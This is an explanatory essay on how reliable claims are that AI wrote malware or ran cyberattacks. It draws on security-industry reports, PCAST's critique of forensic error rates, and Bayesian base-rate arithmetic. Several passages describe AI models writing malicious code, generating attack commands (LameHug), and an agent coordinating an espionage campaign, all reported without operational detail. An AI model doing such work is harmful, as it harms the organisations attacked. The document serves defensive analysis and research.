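# How reliable are forensic claims that AI was involved in an attack or artifact?

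## What it means to say that AI was involved

A forensic claim of AI involvement is a statement that a generative AI system contributed to an attack or artifact. Generative AI is software that produces text, program code, images or sound on request. The best-known kind is the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots and coding assistants. An artifact is anything left for examination, such as a program, script, message, image or recording. Security companies make these claims about break-ins and malicious software, universities about essays, and newsrooms and courts about photographs and voices.

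AI's contribution can range from correcting the spelling in a fraudulent email to choosing every command in a break-in. An investigator can be right about one contribution and wrong about another, so nobody can say how often claims of "AI involvement" are correct unless the people making them specify the contribution.

### Five claims in one

In early 2026, IBM's threat research team, X-Force, found what it called "a likely AI-generated novel malware" during a ransomware attack. IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* names the malware Slopoly and describes it as a script in PowerShell, the command language built into Windows. The script contacted a remote server every 30 seconds and checked for new commands every 50 seconds. A reader could draw five different claims from the phrase "likely AI-generated novel malware," and IBM had different evidence for each.

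The claim that a model wrote the script rests on style. IBM's analysts noted extensive comments, thorough logging and error handling, accurately named variables, and an unused function that may have survived from repeated rounds of prompting. One comment calls the script "polymorphic", meaning able to rewrite its own code, but the script can't do this. IBM concluded that this "strongly suggests" an LLM was involved. The analysts also thought that a builder, a program that generates copies with different settings, had produced this copy, but they never recovered the builder. If they are right, the model contributed to a template or the builder rather than directly to the file on the server.

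IBM classified the case as malware development and did not claim that a model ran the operation. It discussed agentic AI, in which a model makes decisions during the attack, as a separate and later stage. A headline about an "AI ransomware attack" would blur that distinction.

The team could not identify the model, but guessed that it was a less advanced one because the code was mediocre. This is weak evidence, since a strong model given a careless prompt can also produce mediocre code.

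The claim about who directed the attack is much firmer, and it would hold even if a person had written all of Slopoly. IBM attributed the intrusion to a group it tracks as Hive0163, whose usual backdoors and ransomware were also found on the network.

It is unclear whether AI changed the outcome of the attack, which might have gone the same way without the Slopoly script. Slopoly kept the attackers connected to the server for more than a week, but they installed it late and had several other backdoors in place, and IBM could not recover any of the commands they sent through it. IBM argues that AI matters here because it shortens development time, but IBM did not measure the time saved in this case.

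IBM inferred from coding style that the malware was "likely" AI-generated and published this on 12 March. IT Brew's *AI-generated malware off to a sloppy start for ransomware actors, IBM says* (2026) dropped the word "likely". So did a summary dated 13 March, labelled as AI-generated, in the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. That summary, *AI-Generated Slopoly Malware Used in Hive0163 Ransomware Attacks* (2026), also added a claim about consequences, presenting the case as a demonstration that AI "amplifies harm in extortion campaigns".

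### Levels of involvement

Several security companies have tried to sort such cases. Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, a November 2026 investigation for the company Bitdefender, uses three categories:

- In an **AI-generated** attack, a model writes the malware itself, often in bulk.
- In an **AI-assisted** attack, people develop the tools themselves and turn to AI to get the job done faster.
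- In an **AI-operated** attack, AI works the intrusion: it chooses and writes the commands, reads the results and adjusts.

"AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" describe how someone made the malware, while "AI-operated" describes who or what is running the attack. An attack can therefore belong to more than one category, or only partly to one. Bitdefender's case, a ransomware intrusion at a group of British schools, looked partly human and partly automated. The investigators could not rule out a person copying commands and results between a chatbot and the victim's network.

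Other companies define the categories differently. Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge* classifies malicious uses of AI by how much autonomy the AI has. Its "AI-generated" category covers any artifact that a model produces and a human then deploys, including code from a coding assistant, so it includes much of what Bitdefender would call AI-assisted. Its "AI-augmented" category covers models that contribute while an attack is under way. Sophos' example is LameHug, malware from 2025 that used a publicly hosted language model to write commands for use against Ukrainian government targets. LameHug is hard to place in Bitdefender's scheme, because a model wrote the commands but humans wrote the program that requested them. The two schemes roughly agree only in their top categories, "AI-orchestrated" and "AI-operated". Anyone comparing reports from the two companies has to check what "AI-generated"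 means in each.

The loosest use of the label involves no AI at all. Criminals disguise ordinary malware as popular AI products, and a broad enough search will count it. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) included cryptocurrency miners that merely had "ChatGPT" in the filename. Sophos separates such fakes from attacks that use AI, which seems right, because a brand name used to lure victims is not evidence of how anyone wrote the code.

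It is practical to record these levels separately, and at least one public register does. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), introduced in Miessler's *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026), listed 289 reported attacks up to 17 November 2026. It grades the evidence that attackers used AI at all, with 146 cases "confirmed", 110 "strong" (a credible firm or agency inferred AI use from artifacts) and 33 "suspected". It separately records how much of the attack the AI ran. The AI assisted a human in 197 cases, was semi-autonomous in 67 and ran on its own in 25. Reports named a model in only 119 cases. So in a "confirmed" case, the model may be unknown and the AI may have done little of the work. The register counts published reports, which its compilers warn are not the same as what happened.

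### When "AI was used somewhere" is nearly always true

The weakest claim that still involves real AI is that someone used it at some point. That is probably true of most attacks now, because the people who write malware are programmers and programmers use AI. In a 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 59% of respondents used AI agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) puts daily use among developers at 40%. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that the respondents chose to take part and that many found the survey through the site. The figures may therefore not hold for programmers in general, let alone for criminals. But even if the true figures were much lower, there would still be many attacks in which someone asked a chatbot about an error message,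 so an investigator learns little about a particular attack from knowing that AI was used at some point.

A claim that AI was involved is hard to refute. In October 2026 attackers interfered with refrigeration systems in French supermarkets, and the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that agents "may have" facilitated the attack. Lawson (2026), in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, found little indication of that. The page Marcus linked to did not mention AI agents, and experts who spoke to *Politico* thought the hackers had most likely used traditional methods against devices exposed to the internet. According to the same *Politico* passage, most people with good or bad intentions online increasingly use AI. That can be true even if this attack used only traditional methods, so it cannot support the claim that agents facilitated the attack.

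Stronger claims of AI involvement need a different kind of evidence. The security company Arctic Wolf, for example, wrote two separate sets of detection rules. One detects signs that a model helped write the code, such as tutorial-style comments, emoji, or web citations pasted in by accident. The other detects programs that contact an AI company's service while they run. Neither kind of evidence establishes the other, since a program that contacts a model may be entirely handwritten.

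A complete list of an attacker's techniques is not enough to show that an AI operated the attack. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compared malicious users of its models against MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue that defenders use to classify attack techniques. A 2025 espionage campaign received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used about as many techniques as medium-risk actors did. The difference was that an AI agent coordinated the work, which the catalogue has no entry for. To show that a model coordinated an attack, an investigator needs the timing and sequence of actions, or records of the model's instructions.

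Identifying the model requires evidence specific to that model, such as an access key inside the malware or the AI company's logs. Identifying the person behind the attack usually depends on evidence from accounts, infrastructure and money, as it did before AI. To show that AI changed the outcome, an investigator has to compare the attack with what the same people would have managed without AI, which a single case rarely allows.

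### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose an investigator settles on one claim, that a model wrote a given script, and tests it with a detector. A detector is software that uses only an artifact's content to score how likely it is that AI made it. To measure the detector's accuracy, a tester needs scripts whose origin is already certain. The ground truth is what actually happened, known independently of the method under test. The tester might have a model write 100 scripts and take another 100 from archives older than the first coding models. The counts below are invented.

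| | AI-made scripts | Human-made scripts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detector flags the script | 80 | 10 |
| Detector does not flag it | 20 | 90 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

**Sensitivity** is the share of AI-made items that a method correctly flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The **false positive rate** is the share of items made without AI that it wrongly flags, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. Judging a method requires both numbers, because a detector that flagged every script would have a sensitivity of 100% but also a false positive rate of 100%.

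The **likelihood ratio** combines them. It is the number of times more probable the evidence is if AI was involved than if it was not:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | AI) / P(evidence | no AI)

The vertical bar means "given". For a flag from this detector, the ratio is 0.80 / 0.10 = 8, so a flag is eight times as probable for an AI-made script as for a human-made one. For no flag, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.90, or about 0.22, which is evidence against the script being AI-made. Even striking evidence has no bearing on the question if its ratio is 1.

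The same arithmetic applies when a human analyst judges code by its style. In *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026), Lindsay Kaye, head of threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, says that tidy comments on every function make her suspect that a model wrote the code. She adds that not all code with such features is AI-generated, and that commenting this way is good practice in ordinary software development, though unusual among malware authors. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on which code a tester puts in the right-hand column of the table. Tidy comments will rarely cause false alarms if the column contains old criminal malware, but they often will if it contains professional code, which lowers the likelihood ratio even though the AI-made scripts have not changed.

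The likelihood ratio also depends on the exact claim. Tidy comments may be much more probable if a model wrote the script than if a person did. But they are presumably about equally probable whether a person or an agent later ran it, so their likelihood ratio for the claim that AI operated the attack is close to 1. The two columns also assume that every script is either AI-made or human-made. Testers have to decide where to put a script that a person drafted and a model tidied up, and if they decide differently, they will report different error rates for the same detector.

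People often confuse the probability of the evidence given AI with the probability of AI given the evidence. The detector flags 80% of AI-made scripts, but that doesn't mean a flagged script has an 80% chance of being AI-made. In the table, 80 of the 90 flagged scripts are AI-made, about 89%, but that figure depends on the tester having collected equal numbers of both kinds. A different mix would change it without changing the sensitivity or the false positive rate. Investigators don't choose the mix in their cases, and it is usually unknown.

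Outside the laboratory, analysts can rarely check a judgment about AI involvement against a known answer. Kaye said that in her current job she had not taken apart any malware written entirely by AI, "at least to my knowledge", and that qualification is fair. If IBM was wrong about Slopoly, analysts might never be able to tell from the script itself.

### The kinds of evidence

Some evidence comes from the content alone. In code, analysts look at comments, names, structure and characteristic mistakes. In prose, detectors measure patterns of wording, such as how predictable each word is to a language model. In images, audio and video, examiners and software search for traces that generation leaves in the pixels or sound. Watermarks are hidden statistical signals that a generator puts into its output so that software can recognise it later, and provenance records are signed data about where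 a file came from and who edited it. During an intrusion, the victim's systems may record the order and timing of commands, which investigators use to infer whether a person or a program was choosing them. Provider records, which are an AI company's logs of prompts, outputs and accounts, come closest to direct observation of what a model did. However, an attacker who runs a model on their own machine leaves no such records.

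## What forensic science learned about its own error rates

Analysts who attribute code or text to AI mostly do so without a measured error rate. Until about fifteen years ago, the same was true of fingerprint and bullet examiners, although criminal courts had accepted their evidence for decades. These examiners compare the features of a mark from a crime scene with those of a sample from a known source, such as a suspect's finger or gun, and judge whether that source made the mark.

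DNA analysis exposed errors in forensic science by providing an independent check on old cases. According to *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by President Obama's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), DNA re-examination had by then exonerated 342 defendants. Many of those cases had relied partly on experts who wrongly told juries that similar hairs, bullets or bite marks implicated the defendant with a high degree of certainty.

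### How trusted methods lost their standing

In 2002 the FBI used DNA to recheck hair comparisons from its own casework. In 80 cases its examiners had found two hairs indistinguishable under the microscope, and in 9 of those (11%) the hairs came from different people. This 11% is the share of declared matches that were wrong, not a false positive rate.

In 2009, a committee of the US National Research Council completed a broader study of forensic science that Congress had ordered. It concluded that courts admitted much forensic evidence, including bite marks and firearm identifications, "without any meaningful scientific validation, determination of error rates, or reliability testing".

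In 2012 the Justice Department and the FBI began reviewing what hair examiners had told courts in more than 3,000 cases. The first results, released in 2015, showed that FBI examiners had given scientifically invalid testimony in more than 95% of the cases where prosecutors used their testimony against a defendant at trial. This figure counts cases in which examiners overstated the evidence, so it isn't an error rate for the hair matches themselves.

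A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million cases, because the FBI had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. As PCAST pointed out, this assumes that every mistake was discovered. Examiners rarely learn the right answer in real cases, so they can't count their errors from casework. Similarly, a security company can't infer a low error rate from never having had to retract an AI attribution.

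The public knew little about this. *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence* (Koehler, 2018) reports that 64% of 322 Americans eligible for jury service believed all three false statements they were given about the scientific support for forensic methods.

### PCAST's two tests

PCAST separated the question of whether a method can work from the question of whether someone has used it properly in a given case.

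A method has **foundational validity** if empirical studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at levels that are known and good enough for the intended use. A method is repeatable if an examiner who sees the same evidence again gives the same answer, and reproducible if other examiners also give that answer.

**Validity as applied** concerns the particular case. The examiner must have shown in tests that they can use the method reliably, and must have used it reliably in this case. They must also report the error rates from the studies, show that the studies' samples resemble the evidence, and claim no more accuracy than the studies support.

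If a method consists of fixed steps, as basic DNA analysis does, scientists can check each one. Fingerprint and firearms examiners rely on judgment, so PCAST wanted testers to treat the examiner as a black box by giving many examiners many problems with known answers and counting the errors. It said the samples should resemble real casework, the examiners should not know the answers, and the researchers should fix their analysis in advance. It also said that people with no stake in the result should run or oversee the work, the data should be open to other scientists, and more than one group should reach similar results.

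| Method | PCAST's verdict in 2016 |
|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple mixture of two | Valid |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Not valid when examiners judge subjectively; some software valid within a narrow range |
| Fingerprints | Valid, but with a substantial false positive rate |
| Firearms | Not yet valid: only one suitable study |
| Bite marks | Far from valid, with little prospect of improvement |
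| Footwear, when linked to one particular shoe | No suitable studies |
| Hair under the microscope | No full evaluation, but the studies cited in its favour did not establish validity |

### Testing fingerprint examiners

In 2004 an FBI examiner wrongly declared with "100 percent certainty" that a print from the Madrid train bombing belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American living in Oregon. An FBI review committee then recommended research into how accurate examiners are, and the FBI carried it out with Noblis, a scientific nonprofit.

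For *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues collected 356 latent prints, which people leave unintentionally on objects, and 484 clear prints taken under controlled conditions. They knew which finger had made each print. They built 744 pairs from these prints, 520 from the same source and 224 from different sources. To make the different-source pairs difficult, they searched the FBI's database, which held prints from over 58 million people, for close but wrong matches.

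Each of 169 examiners received about 100 randomly assigned pairs of fingerprints. Software displayed the latent print first, and the examiner decided whether it was good enough to use. If so, the software displayed the second print, and the examiner chose between identification (same source), exclusion (different sources) and inconclusive. Examiners could not return to earlier pairs.

The examiners made 17,121 decisions and rejected the latent print as unusable in 23% of them. They made 6 false identifications in 4,083 comparisons (about 0.15%) of different-source pairs where the latent print was good enough for identification. They missed matches far more often, wrongly excluding 7.5% of same-source pairs, and 85% of examiners did so at least once. Yet 65% of participants had said they were not aware of having made such an error since their training.

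PCAST recalculated the false positive rate without the inconclusive answers and got 6 in 3,628, or 1 in 604. It also gave an upper 95% confidence bound of 1 in 306, which is the figure it wanted jurors to hear. A study samples only some of the possible comparisons, so the true rate may be higher than the observed one, and the bound marks how high it could reasonably be. The calculation is simplest when nobody makes an error. For *n* independent tests with no errors:

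upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When a study finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is the rate at which a study of that size would find no errors only 5% of the time. The bound is 3% for 100 tests and 26% for 10, so finding no errors in a small study is weak evidence that the error rate is low.

The examiners knew they were taking a test, most were volunteers, and the FBI was studying its own discipline. The test also left out the second examiner who checks identifications in many laboratories. That check could make errors less common in real casework than in the test, since no two examiners made the same false identification. But other facts about a case could bias examiners and make errors more common.

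The error rate is also easy to misstate. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, explained the published false positive rate of 0.1% as one wrong answer in every 1,000 declared matches. The false positive rate is actually the share of different-source pairs that examiners wrongly declared matches. The two figures were close in this test, where about 0.2% of declared matches were wrong, but they would diverge if same-source pairs were rare.

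When the Miami-Dade police tested fingerprint examiners, they found 42 false positives in 995 conclusive answers, or 1 in 24, with an upper bound of 1 in 18. The high rate is surprising because the test should have been easier than one using lookalike prints found by searching a large database. The researchers suspected that 35 of the errors were clerical. Leaving those out would lower the upper bound to 1 in 73, but PCAST objected to removing errors after seeing the results, and real casework has clerical errors too.

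R. Austin Hicklin and colleagues ran the newest large study in 2022 and published it as *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025). It used the FBI's newer and larger database, which can return even closer wrong matches. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, count 156 examiners and 14,224 responses, 11,394 of them on different-source pairs. False identifications made up 0.2% of the different-source responses, or about 0.3% when inconclusive and unusable ones are excluded, so the larger database did not produce an obvious rise in errors. A single participant made most of the false identifications, so the average is too low for that person and too high for the others as a group.

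### Firearms and the effect of an easy test

Firearms examiners compare the fine marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. Under their professional association's theory, an examiner may declare that two items came from the same gun when their marks are in "sufficient agreement". The association defines sufficient agreement as the examiner being convinced that different guns are extremely unlikely to have made the marks, a definition that PCAST called circular.

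Examiners had nevertheless done almost perfectly in many studies, and PCAST found that the studies' design explained much of this. In a closed-set study, the gun that fired each questioned bullet is always among the candidates, so an examiner can score perfectly by choosing the closest match. Four such studies produced only 2 false positives and 23 inconclusive answers in 10,230 responses.

In a Miami-Dade firearms study, the correct gun was missing for two of the 15 questioned samples. For those two, examiners gave 188 exclusions, 138 inconclusive answers and 4 false positives. About 2% of the conclusive answers were false positives, roughly 100 times the rate in the closed-set studies. The upper bound on that rate was about 5%.

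PCAST accepted only one firearms study as properly designed. The Ames Laboratory, a government laboratory with no ties to law enforcement, gave 218 examiners 15 problems each, using cartridge cases from 25 new pistols of the same model. In ten of the 15 problems, the cartridge cases came from different guns. Of the conclusive answers to these problems, 1 in 66 was a false positive, with an upper bound of 1 in 46. Five examiners made 20 of the 22 false positives.

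PCAST objected in 2016 that there was only one black-box study of firearms examiners. Researchers have since published more, including one by Monson and colleagues in 2023.

### Is "inconclusive" an error?

The rate of 1 in 66 depends on what happens to the inconclusive answers. Examiners in the Ames study made 2,178 comparisons between different guns, with 1,421 eliminations, 735 inconclusive answers and 22 false positives. There are three ways to turn these counts into an error rate:

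| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count them as correct | 22 / 2,178 | 1.0%, or 1 in 99 |
| Leave them out | 22 / 1,443 | 1.5%, or 1 in 66 |
| Count them as errors | 757 / 2,178 | 34.8%, or about 1 in 3 |

Counting inconclusive answers as correct rewards examiners for avoiding difficult comparisons. In an FBI firearms study from 2005, examiners made no false matches in 704 different-source comparisons, but 97% of their answers were inconclusive, leaving only about 18 conclusive ones. By the formula above, the error rate could be as high as 15% even if those 18 tests were independent, and they were not.

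Counting inconclusive decisions as errors overstates the error rate. Some marks really are too poor to support a conclusion, and an examiner who says so has not accused anyone. Ulery and colleagues note that knowing where a print came from doesn't show whether it contained enough detail for an expert to decide. The best available guide is what other examiners concluded from the same pair of prints, and they often disagree.

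PCAST left inconclusive answers out of its error rates because the evidence that reaches a jury is usually a definite conclusion. It gave the example of a method that produces 990 inconclusive answers and 10 false positives in 1,000 tests, which would be wrong in 1% of all tests but in 100% of its conclusions. PCAST's choice seems right for someone facing an accusation, but the inconclusive rate should still be reported with the error rate, because a method that is rarely wrong may also rarely give an answer. And if examiners are more cautious in tests than at work, even the error rate among conclusive answers will understate how often they are wrong at work.

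### The argument over testing

Prosecutors and forensic organisations criticised the 2016 report, and several of the organisations argued that validity could rest on something other than black-box tests. PCAST (2017) replied in an addendum that research suggesting no two fingerprints are identical may justify developing a method, but can't establish how often examiners match the wrong ones. Experience, certification and good manuals help people apply a valid method correctly, but they can't establish that the method is valid. None of the critics had named another way to establish validity.

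The Justice Department had said that PCAST overlooked many published studies. When PCAST asked for them, the department replied in December 2016 that it had none to add.

PCAST took the same position on software. Mark Perlin, the developer of a program for interpreting DNA mixtures, argued that it needed no empirical testing because its likelihood-ratio mathematics could not wrongly implicate anyone. PCAST replied that the mathematics was sound but relied on assumptions about DNA profiles that could be wrong. In a New York murder case, Perlin's program and a competitor's had reached different conclusions about whether a sample contained a trace of the defendant's DNA.

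In 2021 the Department of Justice published a statement on PCAST's claims, partly because courts had begun to cite PCAST when limiting firearms evidence. The statement rejected three of those claims: that feature comparison belongs to metrology, the science of measurement; that researchers can validate a method only by meeting all of a fixed set of design criteria; and that only "appropriately designed" black-box studies can establish error rates.

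The department argued that forensic examiners do not measure anything, and that key parts of PCAST's report therefore have limited relevance to their work. It relied on the international vocabulary of metrology that PCAST had cited, which defines measurement as obtaining the value of a quantity. A quantity has a magnitude, while properties the vocabulary calls nominal, such as the colour of a paint sample, do not. Examiners compare patterns by eye and report conclusions in words such as "source identification", which the department did not count as measurement.

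The department has a fair point about the vocabulary, but error rates are needed either way. A tester can count how often people name the colour of a paint sample wrongly, even if they measure nothing. The claim that two prints came from the same finger is likewise either true or false without any measurement.

The department also argued that the law allows experts to testify from experience alone. That may be correct, but it does not show that experienced examiners are more accurate. In the FBI–Noblis study, examiners' length of experience did not correlate significantly with how often they correctly matched or excluded prints, or with how often they missed a match.

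The objection to treating the criteria as all-or-nothing is stronger, because PCAST did not treat its own criteria that way. It wanted validation studies to be run by people with no stake in the outcome, yet it declared fingerprint analysis valid based largely on two studies, one by the FBI and one by a police department. A flawed study can still be informative if readers know which way the flaw is likely to bias the result.

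### What to ask of an AI attribution

PCAST was writing about evidence in court and accepted that investigators may use exploratory methods. A security analyst can reasonably treat tidy comments in a script as a lead. But once the analyst publishes a finding that AI wrote the script, or a university acts on a similar finding about an essay, other people have to rely on the method and need to know how well it works.

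Anyone assessing a claim that AI was involved should first ask whether the method behind it has been tested on artifacts of known origin. A long list of past attributions is not such a test, just as 11 million fingerprint identifications were not. Nor is a probability reported by a detector, since Perlin's program also produced precise numbers. If the method depends on an analyst's judgment, the test has to include analysts.

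Who ran the test also matters. A company that sells a detector has an interest in the result, much as the FBI did. Its figures may be right, but someone else needs to confirm them with data that others can check.

The test material should resemble the case. Fingerprint tests needed smudged prints and similar prints from different people. Tests on code would include well-commented professional scripts. A test of whether a method can name the model behind a text needs some texts from models not on the candidate list, or it repeats the closed-set mistake. Unlike fingerprints, AI output also changes as developers release new models, so an error rate measured on last year's output may not hold for this year's.

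Finally, whoever tests a detector should report the results as counts. A claim of "99% accuracy" could hide a high false positive rate, many discarded "uncertain" results, or a test with very few human-made items. If a detector flags none of 100 human-written scripts, its false positive rate could still be as high as 3%.

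## How common AI use is, and why it changes what a test result means

Even if testers have measured a method's error rates the way PCAST recommended, an investigator who gets a positive result can't work out how likely it is that AI was involved from those rates alone. That also depends on the base rate, which is the share of comparable cases in which AI was involved.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule combines the base rate with the evidence. It is simplest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. If AI is involved in one case in five, the odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25.

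The rule gives one probability for each possibility:

P(AI | evidence) = P(evidence | AI) × P(AI) / P(evidence)

P(no AI | evidence) = P(evidence | no AI) × P(no AI) / P(evidence)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(evidence) and leaves:

P(AI | evidence) / P(no AI | evidence) = [P(AI) / P(no AI)] × [P(evidence | AI) / P(evidence | no AI)]

The last bracket is the likelihood ratio, so in words:

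posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate, and the posterior odds also account for the evidence. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

A test with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% is better than many real detectors. When it flags a case, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. If 1 case in 1,000 involves AI, the prior odds are 1/999 and the posterior odds are 90/999, or about 0.09. The probability that a flagged case involves AI is 0.09 / 1.09, or about 8%. The table shows the same calculation as counts, for 100,000 cases at three base rates.

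| Base rate | AI cases flagged | Other cases flagged | Chance that a flagged case involves AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 950 | 83% |
| 80% | 72,000 | 200 | 99.7% |

The test has the same error rates in all three rows. Most flags in the first row are false because there are so many cases without AI that 1% of them outnumber 90% of the AI cases.

The base rate matters just as much when the test doesn't flag a case. The likelihood ratio for no flag is 0.10 / 0.99, or about 0.1. An unflagged case therefore has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of involving AI if the base rate is 1 in 1,000, and a 29% chance if the base rate is 80%.

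An investigator who doesn't know the base rate can calculate how high it must be for a flag to be convincing. To be 95% sure after a flag from this test, the investigator needs posterior odds of at least 19. A flag multiplies the odds by 90, so the prior odds must be at least 19/90, which is a base rate of about 17%. It is easier to argue about whether the base rate is above 17% than to estimate it exactly.

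### Each claim has its own base rate

Since so many programmers use AI at work, the base rate for "someone used AI while writing this code" is probably high for recent malware. The base rate for "an AI ran this intrusion" is probably much lower. The register *AI Hacking Incidents* listed only 25 attacks that AI ran on its own, while *Worldwide Ransomware, 2024* (2025), from the US government's Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, counted 5,289 ransomware attacks worldwide in a single year. The register surely misses some AI-run attacks, but it would have to miss a great many for such attacks to be common. An investigator who applies the base rate for AI help with code to a claim that an AI ran an intrusion could put the claim's probability at 99.7% when 8% would be nearer the truth.

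The base rate depends on which scripts count as comparable. It differs between a script from 2019 and one from last month, and between a randomly chosen script and one that a client sent in because it already looked machine-written. The client's suspicion raises the base rate, but if the tidy comments caused that suspicion, the investigator can't count them again as evidence.

Security companies disagree, even in general terms, about how common AI use is. In the Slopoly report, as quoted by CIO Dive, IBM described criminals' and spies' use of AI as "still in the early stages". Arctic Wolf, whose data end a month before that report, called AI-assisted malware development "a routine part of the attacker workflow". Both statements may be defensible, since one could be about all attackers and the other about people who write scripts, but neither includes a figure.

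Some published estimates of AI use are so doubtful that relying on them is worse than having no estimate. *Large Language Models (LLMs) and Generative AI in Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2026), a survey of research, includes a table that puts the share of malware detections involving LLM assistance at 2% in 2021 and a "projected" 50% in 2025. The 2021 figure implies nearly 1.7 million such detections in a year when few people had access to a model that could write working code. The 2025 figure was still a projection, although the survey is dated July 2026. With the example test, a flagged file is 65% likely to involve AI if the base rate is 2%, and 99% likely if it is 50%.

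### Twelve files out of 405

In August 2026 Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published one of the few attempts to compare AI-linked malware in public collections with what reaches real targets. The team gathered 405 files from the company's malware analysis service, the file-sharing service VirusTotal, and published research. It then searched data from customers' computers for the same files and found 12 (3%).

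The 3% is the share of the 405 files that turned up on customers' machines, and all 405 were collected because they had some link to AI. It doesn't measure how much malware is made with AI. To estimate that, the team would have needed to work out how much of all the malware on those machines a model had helped to write. The collection would also have missed any malware that a model wrote without leaving an obvious trace.

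The link to AI was often weak. Unit 42 accepted files in which AI was part of the program, part of the delivery or only part of the branding. Among the 12 files on customers' machines, only the FunkSec ransomware came with an assessment, by several research groups, that an LLM had helped to write it. Unit 42 lists eight FunkSec variants, which matches the total of 12, although its text says seven. The other four files were a fake recipe app, a fake Dropbox installer, a password stealer from an attack that earlier reporting had called AI-enabled, and a file included because it arrived alongside AI-branded lures. Unit 42 gave no specific evidence that a model had written any of those four.

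The data from customers' computers ran from December 2024 to June 2025, so they were more than a year old at publication. Any file that criminals created after June 2025 counted as absent, however widely they used it. The search also relied on hashes, which are fingerprints computed from a file's exact contents. If an attacker rebuilds a program with one small change, the hash changes and the search misses it. This matters because the FunkSec developers produced at least seven builds in six days.

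*AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) treats the result as a measure of success, and Unit 42 drew a similar conclusion about malware authors' failure to get past defences. The data can't support this. Many of the 405 files were demonstrations or security tests that nobody had tried to use against a victim. There was also no comparison group, so the data can't show whether AI affected success. Ordinary malware files from the same collections may have turned up on customers' machines at the same 3% rate. Counting files is also a poor way to count attacks, since the fake recipe app alone appeared at more than 50 organisations.

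The study does support the narrower conclusion that public collections contain a lot of AI-linked malware that no criminal ever deployed. A base rate estimated by counting AI-linked files in these collections will probably be too high for real attacks.

### More than 22,000 files that matched a rule

Arctic Wolf's collection is about 55 times as large as Unit 42's. Between February 2025 and February 2026, the company found 22,331 files in malware repositories that matched its rules for signs of AI. The collections differ in size mostly because Unit 42 assembled a list from analysis reports and research, while Arctic Wolf counted every file that contained certain patterns.

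The rules are the only evidence of AI for nearly all of these files. A rule for emoji in scripts, mainly the batch files that automate tasks in Windows, produced 30% of the matches, and a rule for emoji in other code produced another 9%. Unusually heavy commenting accounted for 5%. A rule for programs that contact an AI service produced 8%, and a rule for programs that contain a key for one produced 7%, though such programs may be handwritten. People can also type emoji and write long comments, and Arctic Wolf published no false positive rate for any of the rules.

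The total is hard to interpret without that rate, and Arctic Wolf also didn't report how many files it searched. Suppose the repositories held 10 million files that people wrote without AI. A false positive rate of 0.2%, excellent by the standards of most detectors, would still produce 20,000 false matches.

Analysts examined 92 of the files by hand, about 0.4% of the total. More than half had names beginning with "deepseek_", after the Chinese company whose R1 model came out in January 2025. The names are good evidence of AI involvement in those files, or at least of what someone wanted to call them. But the analysts chose the files for variety, novelty and distinctive clues about who made them, so such clues will be more common in these 92 than in a random sample, and the results can't be extended to the other 22,239.

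Arctic Wolf also reported that signature-based antivirus software detected nothing in 39% of the files, and took this as a sign that the malware was new or built to evade detection. Some of those files may not have been malware. The company linked a surge in submissions to R1's release, but its monthly counts begin in February 2025, after the release, so they don't show the level before it. The count rose from 155 in February to 1,441 in March, then stayed between about 1,300 and 2,500 a month. The rise could come from attackers adopting the model or from data collection starting partway through February.

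### The paper that said 80%

The most widely repeated base rate came from an April 2025 working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* attributed 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware attacks (80.83%) to "AI-enabled Threat Actors". Two of its four authors were from Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research group at MIT's business school, and two were from Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

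The figure counts every attack in 2024 by eight ransomware groups that the paper labelled AI-enabled, including 815 by LockBit and 548 by RansomHub. It is not based on evidence about individual attacks. Even if every label was correct, the figure would give the share of attacks by groups that had used AI for something, not the share of attacks that used AI.

The support for the labels was weak. The table of attack counts cites one source for each group. For Akira, which carried out 314 attacks in 2024, the source is a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". For LockBit, it is a government advisory on the group's tools and techniques. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, announced that advisory in June 2023, so it can't show that attacks in 2024 used AI. Judging by their titles, only the sources for Akira and FunkSec are about AI, and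 FunkSec carried out just 74 of the 2,811 attacks. A longer table of 29 actors that supposedly use AI cites a Microsoft blog post and a list on the code-sharing site GitHub, but it doesn't describe what any particular group did with AI.

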